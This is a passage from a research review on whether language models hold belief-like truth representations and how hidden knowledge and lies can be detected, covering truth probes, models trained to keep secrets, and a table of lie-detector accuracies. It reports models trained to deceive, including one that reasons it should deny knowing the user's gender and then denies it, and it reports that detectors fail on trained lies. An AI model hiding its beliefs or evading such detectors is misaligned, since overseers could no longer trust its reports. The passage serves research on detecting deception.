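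They also show why negated statements are useful in training. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, t for truth and a for how closely the words are associated. Each is 1 or −1. For plain statements such as "Paris is in France", t and a agree. Marks and Tegmark find a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives

(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

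so the direction mixes truth with association. For negated statements t and a disagree. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the averages are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and the difference is (2, 0), which is truth alone.

Model size also made a difference. In Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In the version with 70 billion parameters, both kinds separated in the same direction, so one probe is more likely to work for both.

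To find where the model stores a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark prompted it to label statements as true or false. They copied activations from "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". Copying the activations at the end of the statement moved the model's answer towards "true". In further experiments, they changed activations directly, which made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This is the best evidence here for a belief-like tag, because the model uses the tag to answer. But the model may compute the tag only because the prompt requests labels. The evidence would be stronger if the same change also affected tasks that don't mention truth, such as giving directions to Chicago.

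*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of how a text predictor could acquire a truth direction. True statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so a model that detects whether a passage has been accurate so far can better predict what comes next. A small one-layer network trained for the paper first stored individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. If large models learn truth directions this way, the direction may have been useful because it indicated what kind of text the model was continuing. It would still track truth, but a model could use it to continue a false passage with more falsehoods, which is not how beliefs normally guide people's actions.

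### Models trained to keep secrets

Researchers can test these methods more directly by giving a model a fact and training it to hide that fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The second followed an instruction written in code but would not reveal the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

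Before looking for the secrets, the researchers checked that the models used them. For example, they asked the gender models questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender but whose wording did not reveal it. The models did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the user's gender. Without that information, the ordinary model did no better than chance.

A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. In the best methods, which did not use activations, the researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model with the secret continue it, or had that model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, but did less well with the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

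Reading the activations helped too, though less. Cywiński and colleagues used tools that translate a model's activations into words or recurring features. The tools gave little or no help when applied to the original models, so what they found came mainly from the training on the secret. They could miss a secret because a model can refuse a direct question without using it, and the secret may then not appear in the activations. The tools looked much better at finding the secret word in an earlier version of the experiment, because training on little except the secret had left artificial traces of it in the activations. Mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training removed this advantage.

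These methods detect something more like a belief than a map. A model that "knows" the user is a woman uses that fact in many answers, but the fact has no parts that mirror the arrangement of something else, as a map's parts do. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether researchers could extract what a predictor's model of a vault implies about the diamond.

It is also hard to establish that a model is hiding a belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model making it believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the sentence or have learned it as a reflex. The paper reviews seven families of models trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

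They then trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One model, which believed that its user was a woman, chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when it translated the user's sentence about going to the bakery into French. Its written reasoning gave the user's gender as the reason. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny it, and did so. The models also relied on their hidden beliefs in new tasks, which makes it less likely that their behavior was just a reflex.

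Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy on the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | the model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | activations after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
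| Apollo probe | activations, with training on prompted lies | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers prompted the original models to lie. Across 31 models of very different sizes, prompted lies were also easier to detect in the more capable ones. So a detector can look reliable on prompted lies but fail on trained ones. The Apollo probe's original results were also too favourable. Its developers reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones, but it caught 73.2 per cent after Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the threshold.

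The judge's high score partly reflects how Cooney and colleagues chose the models. They verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, which the judge also reads. They recognise that this is circular, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can detect, and a model that hid its belief in every setting would never be included.

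Even a perfect lie detector could miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. If a thief had covered the camera with a photograph, for instance, the vault's system could truthfully report that the screen shows a diamond on its pedestal. A probe for false statements would have nothing to detect, but a reporter that translated the predictor's model could still reveal the theft.

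A closer test of the vault problem would use a predictor trained on simulated vaults in which screens sometimes hide thefts and later rip, so that accurate prediction depends on what is behind them. Researchers would train a reporter only on cases that a viewer could judge correctly, then take a case with an intact screen and edit the predictor's activations to move the diamond behind it. If the predicted video changed only after the rip, and in the right way, the predictor would be using the edited state. A direct translator's answer about where the diamond was before the rip should change with the edit, but a human simulator's should stay the same because a viewer would still see the same screen.
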